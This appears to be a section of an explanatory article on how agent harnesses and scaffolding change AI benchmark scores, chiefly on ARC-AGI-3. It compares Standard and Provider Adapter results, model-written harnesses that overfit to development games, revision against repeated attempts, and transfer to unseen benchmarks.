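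The exact shares are very uncertain. Each score comes from one counted run per game, and when Lencevicius repeated one run on FT09 with the same settings, the score fell from 58.2% to 18.1%. Counting a different FT09 run would make the third average 49.7%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the two official harnesses were already known to differ widely.

### Two scores for each model

The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. ARC Prize's testing policy defines the "Standard" harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company and lets the model carry notes forward. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses each company's own features for managing long histories, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Harnesses that include strategies for the games remain on the community leaderboard.

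The difference became hard to ignore in September 2026 with the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are some of its results on the semi-private games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

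In the Standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

A strong model can partly overcome the limits of the Standard harness by taking good notes. Astra invented a compact shorthand for object positions, control functions and the remaining steps of its plans. This partly supports the foundation's view that the minimal interface tests a real ability, though that ability may be note-taking more than learning a game.

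Scores from the two harnesses are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model saturated the benchmark at 99.9%. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness, Standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

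The latest results date from 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports them as follows:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by 20 points in one column and by less than three in the other. Both scores are accurate, but the Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer gets from the company's own products.

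These results settle part of the original dispute. By September, a model could learn unfamiliar games better than most people, with scaffolding that included nothing about the games. In March, it was reasonable to read scores below 1% as evidence that models couldn't learn such games. Those low scores came partly from the models and partly from a harness that made them forget. Nobody has published adapter scores for the March models, so how much each contributed is unknown.

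### Harnesses that models write

If a person writes the harness, that person deserves some of the credit for its score. Having the model write its own harness seems to avoid this problem, and Lehmann and Vahdati tested how well it works. They gave a model a programming tool, instructions for connecting to the games and an almost empty folder. The model wrote a harness, played five development games with it, and received the scores and logs. It revised the code, played again and revised it once more. Nobody edited the code or gave advice in between. The researchers ran all three versions on 20 other public games that the model couldn't draw on for its revisions.

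They repeated this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 "lineages" of harnesses. The averages were:

| | Five development games | 20 held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 26.1% | 24.5% |
| Change after two revisions | +8.4 points | +2.8 points |

The gain was 5.6 points larger on the development games than on the held-out games (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 9.8), so progress on the development games overstated general progress by that amount. The first versions scored about the same on both sets, so the held-out games were not harder to begin with. The interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the revisions may not have helped on new games.

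A model can therefore overfit a harness to a few games, just as a person can. The average also hides large changes in both directions. In one lineage, GPT-5.6 Sol changed how its harness handled memory and limited its decisions, and the held-out score rose from 29.2% to 53.6%. In another, it replaced a continuous chain of replies with separate queries and a small memory, in effect introducing the kind of forgetting that OpenAI had complained about. This cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44.0% to 22.0%.

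The models were also poor at judging their own revisions. They could have kept the previous version but never did. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that if each lineage had used whichever version scored best on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.5 points, and five lineages would have got worse instead of 12. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new data.

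Human-written harnesses did much better on the same games. With Claude Opus 5, the models' final harnesses averaged 40.0% on the 20 held-out games, while Tycho, a harness by Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague, scored 100% on all 25. But the Tycho team used all the public games to choose between versions, so none of these games were held out for Tycho. The comparison shows that a much better harness is possible for these games, but not how well Tycho would do on others.

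### Better harnesses or more attempts

Revising a harness takes many runs, and extra runs can raise a score by themselves, as voting does. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, argue that earlier studies of automatic revision never checked for this. They compared it with simpler uses of a similar budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. Each method had a budget of five rounds. The scores are averages over three models:

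| Method | Without test cases | With test cases, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test cases, the model had to judge its own work, and revising a shared harness worked slightly worse than leaving it unchanged. With test cases to show whether an attempt had succeeded, all the methods scored higher, and revising the attempts worked slightly better than revising a harness for each task. A single attempt scored 69.7% with the revised harness and 67.6% with the original, a difference of about two tasks, so most of the apparent progress came from having five chances. The researchers also report that the revised harnesses generalized poorly to tasks not used for the revisions.

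On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the model scored 80% higher, in relative terms, when it revised its harness for each game than when it spent the same budget on repeated attempts with a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that such games suit the method because they are difficult, work in unfamiliar ways and give detailed feedback on progress.

This doesn't contradict Lehmann and Vahdati, because revising a harness for the game at hand is closer to a player taking notes and requires no transfer to other games. As long as no person supplies the rules, it makes sense to credit the model and its tools with what they learn this way. But an agent that has already played the game several times is no longer comparable with people playing it for the first time.

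### Transfer to other benchmarks

*The Trinity* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger transfer. Their system sorts tasks by the abilities they require, such as tracking the state of a game or checking hypotheses, and builds small practice worlds for each ability. It then revises parts of the harness based on how an agent performs in those worlds. The agent was always Claude Opus 5 with unchanged weights. They developed the harnesses on 28 benchmarks and tested them on 18 others, where the average score rose by 26 points over four rounds.

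ARC-AGI-3 was one of the 28 benchmarks in the training set, so its rise from 41.0% to 53.6% between the first and fourth rounds isn't evidence of transfer. The other 27 range from Mastermind and chess tactics to a simulated warehouse inspection. The 18 "unseen" benchmarks include NetHack, Hanabi and poker, which are different enough from the training set to make transfer interesting. Others are closer to it. Both sets contain pencil-and-paper logic puzzles, and two of the unseen benchmarks are robot versions of tasks the system had practised in simulation. Scores on the robot tasks rose from 0% to 60%. Without them, the average gain on the unseen benchmarks is 22 points.

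"Unseen" also needs a qualification. Before each evaluation, the agent made five practice attempts at the benchmark, including the unseen ones, and wrote a summary of what it had learned. A table in the paper separates this practice from the revised harness after the first round:

| | 28 training benchmarks | 18 unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| Revised harness, no practice | 57.0 | 47.3 |
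| Original harness with practice | 58.9 | 48.7 |
| Both | 63.8 | 53.5 |

Without practice, the revised harness gained 18 points on the training benchmarks and 10 on the unseen ones. The 10-point gain is the study's cleanest evidence of transfer. As Lehmann and Vahdati also found, gains were larger where the harness was developed than elsewhere. Practice with the original harness helped slightly more than the revision did.

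Tang and colleagues do not give scores without practice for the later rounds. By the time of their final result, the system consisted of several specialized harnesses, and one had to be chosen for each task. The headline averages match those of an "oracle" that picks the best harness for each task after seeing the results, which is impossible in real use. When the model chose, the unseen average was 61.0 instead of 63.6, still about 12 points above the 48.7 that the original harness scored with practice. With a random choice it was 46.2, below the original harness, so the specialized harnesses seem to help only on the right tasks.

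So harnesses can improve results on benchmarks that weren't used to develop them. The broad range of training tasks may explain why the transfer was stronger than in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, which had five games and two revisions, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### A test for scaffolding

A fair test of scaffolding would fix all of it first and then measure the same model on tasks that its authors had not seen, with and without it:

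benefit = score with the scaffolding − score with a minimal harness

The authors may be people or models, since both can overfit. Many tasks are needed because the benefit of a harness can vary widely between them. The Duke harness added 97 points on TR87 and none on BP35. Both sides also need the same budget, or the benefit may come from extra attempts.

Fixing the scaffolding includes fixing the rules for choosing between models and runs. A harness called Schema reached about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5 and kept the better result. They chose this rule in advance, but it depends on scores from the same games on which they report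 their result. A plain comparison would give both models one run each.

The scaffolding in the Provider Adapter does well on this test. OpenAI built its memory features for general use, the semi-private games were not public, and the scaffolding raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. Some information about the games could have leaked, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers, although it requires the companies not to keep the data.

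Harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 can also work on hidden games. In the foundation's 2026 competition, entrants had to submit programs that run offline, and Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. Its earlier entry, "The Duck", had won a mid-season prize. ARC Prize (2026) describes The Duck as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much like the Duke harness. So a design close to the one the paper had used as a warning did well that same season on games its developers had never seen. The competition doesn't show how much of the score came from the harness, because it didn't include a run of the same model in a minimal harness.

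Passing the test on new games doesn't make a harness useful for anything else. As with the Blocksworld prompts, scaffolding can be more or less specific:

| Scaffolding | What people put into it | Where it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded moves | The solution | One game |
| Strategies for exploring grid games | Knowledge of the benchmark | Other games of this kind |
| Code for searching past moves | A tool for using records | Long tasks with a detailed history |
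| Retained reasoning and compaction | A way to keep earlier conclusions | Nearly any long task |

The new tasks should therefore match the claim. Hidden games are needed to test whether a harness plays unfamiliar grid games well, but testing whether it makes agents better in general requires other benchmarks, as in *The Trinity*.

Tasks that are new to the people who built the harness may still be familiar to the model. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an older ARC puzzle given as a grid of numbers, correctly referred to the numbers by the colours ARC assigns to them. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so the model had probably seen many such puzzles in training. Such exposure can undermine claims about the model's own ability to learn, but it has less effect on a comparison with and without the harness, since both conditions use the same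 model.

Hidden tasks also become less useful with repeated use, as information about them leaks and models improve. ARC Prize plans to replace its benchmarks about once a year, and Faisal reports that it aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.
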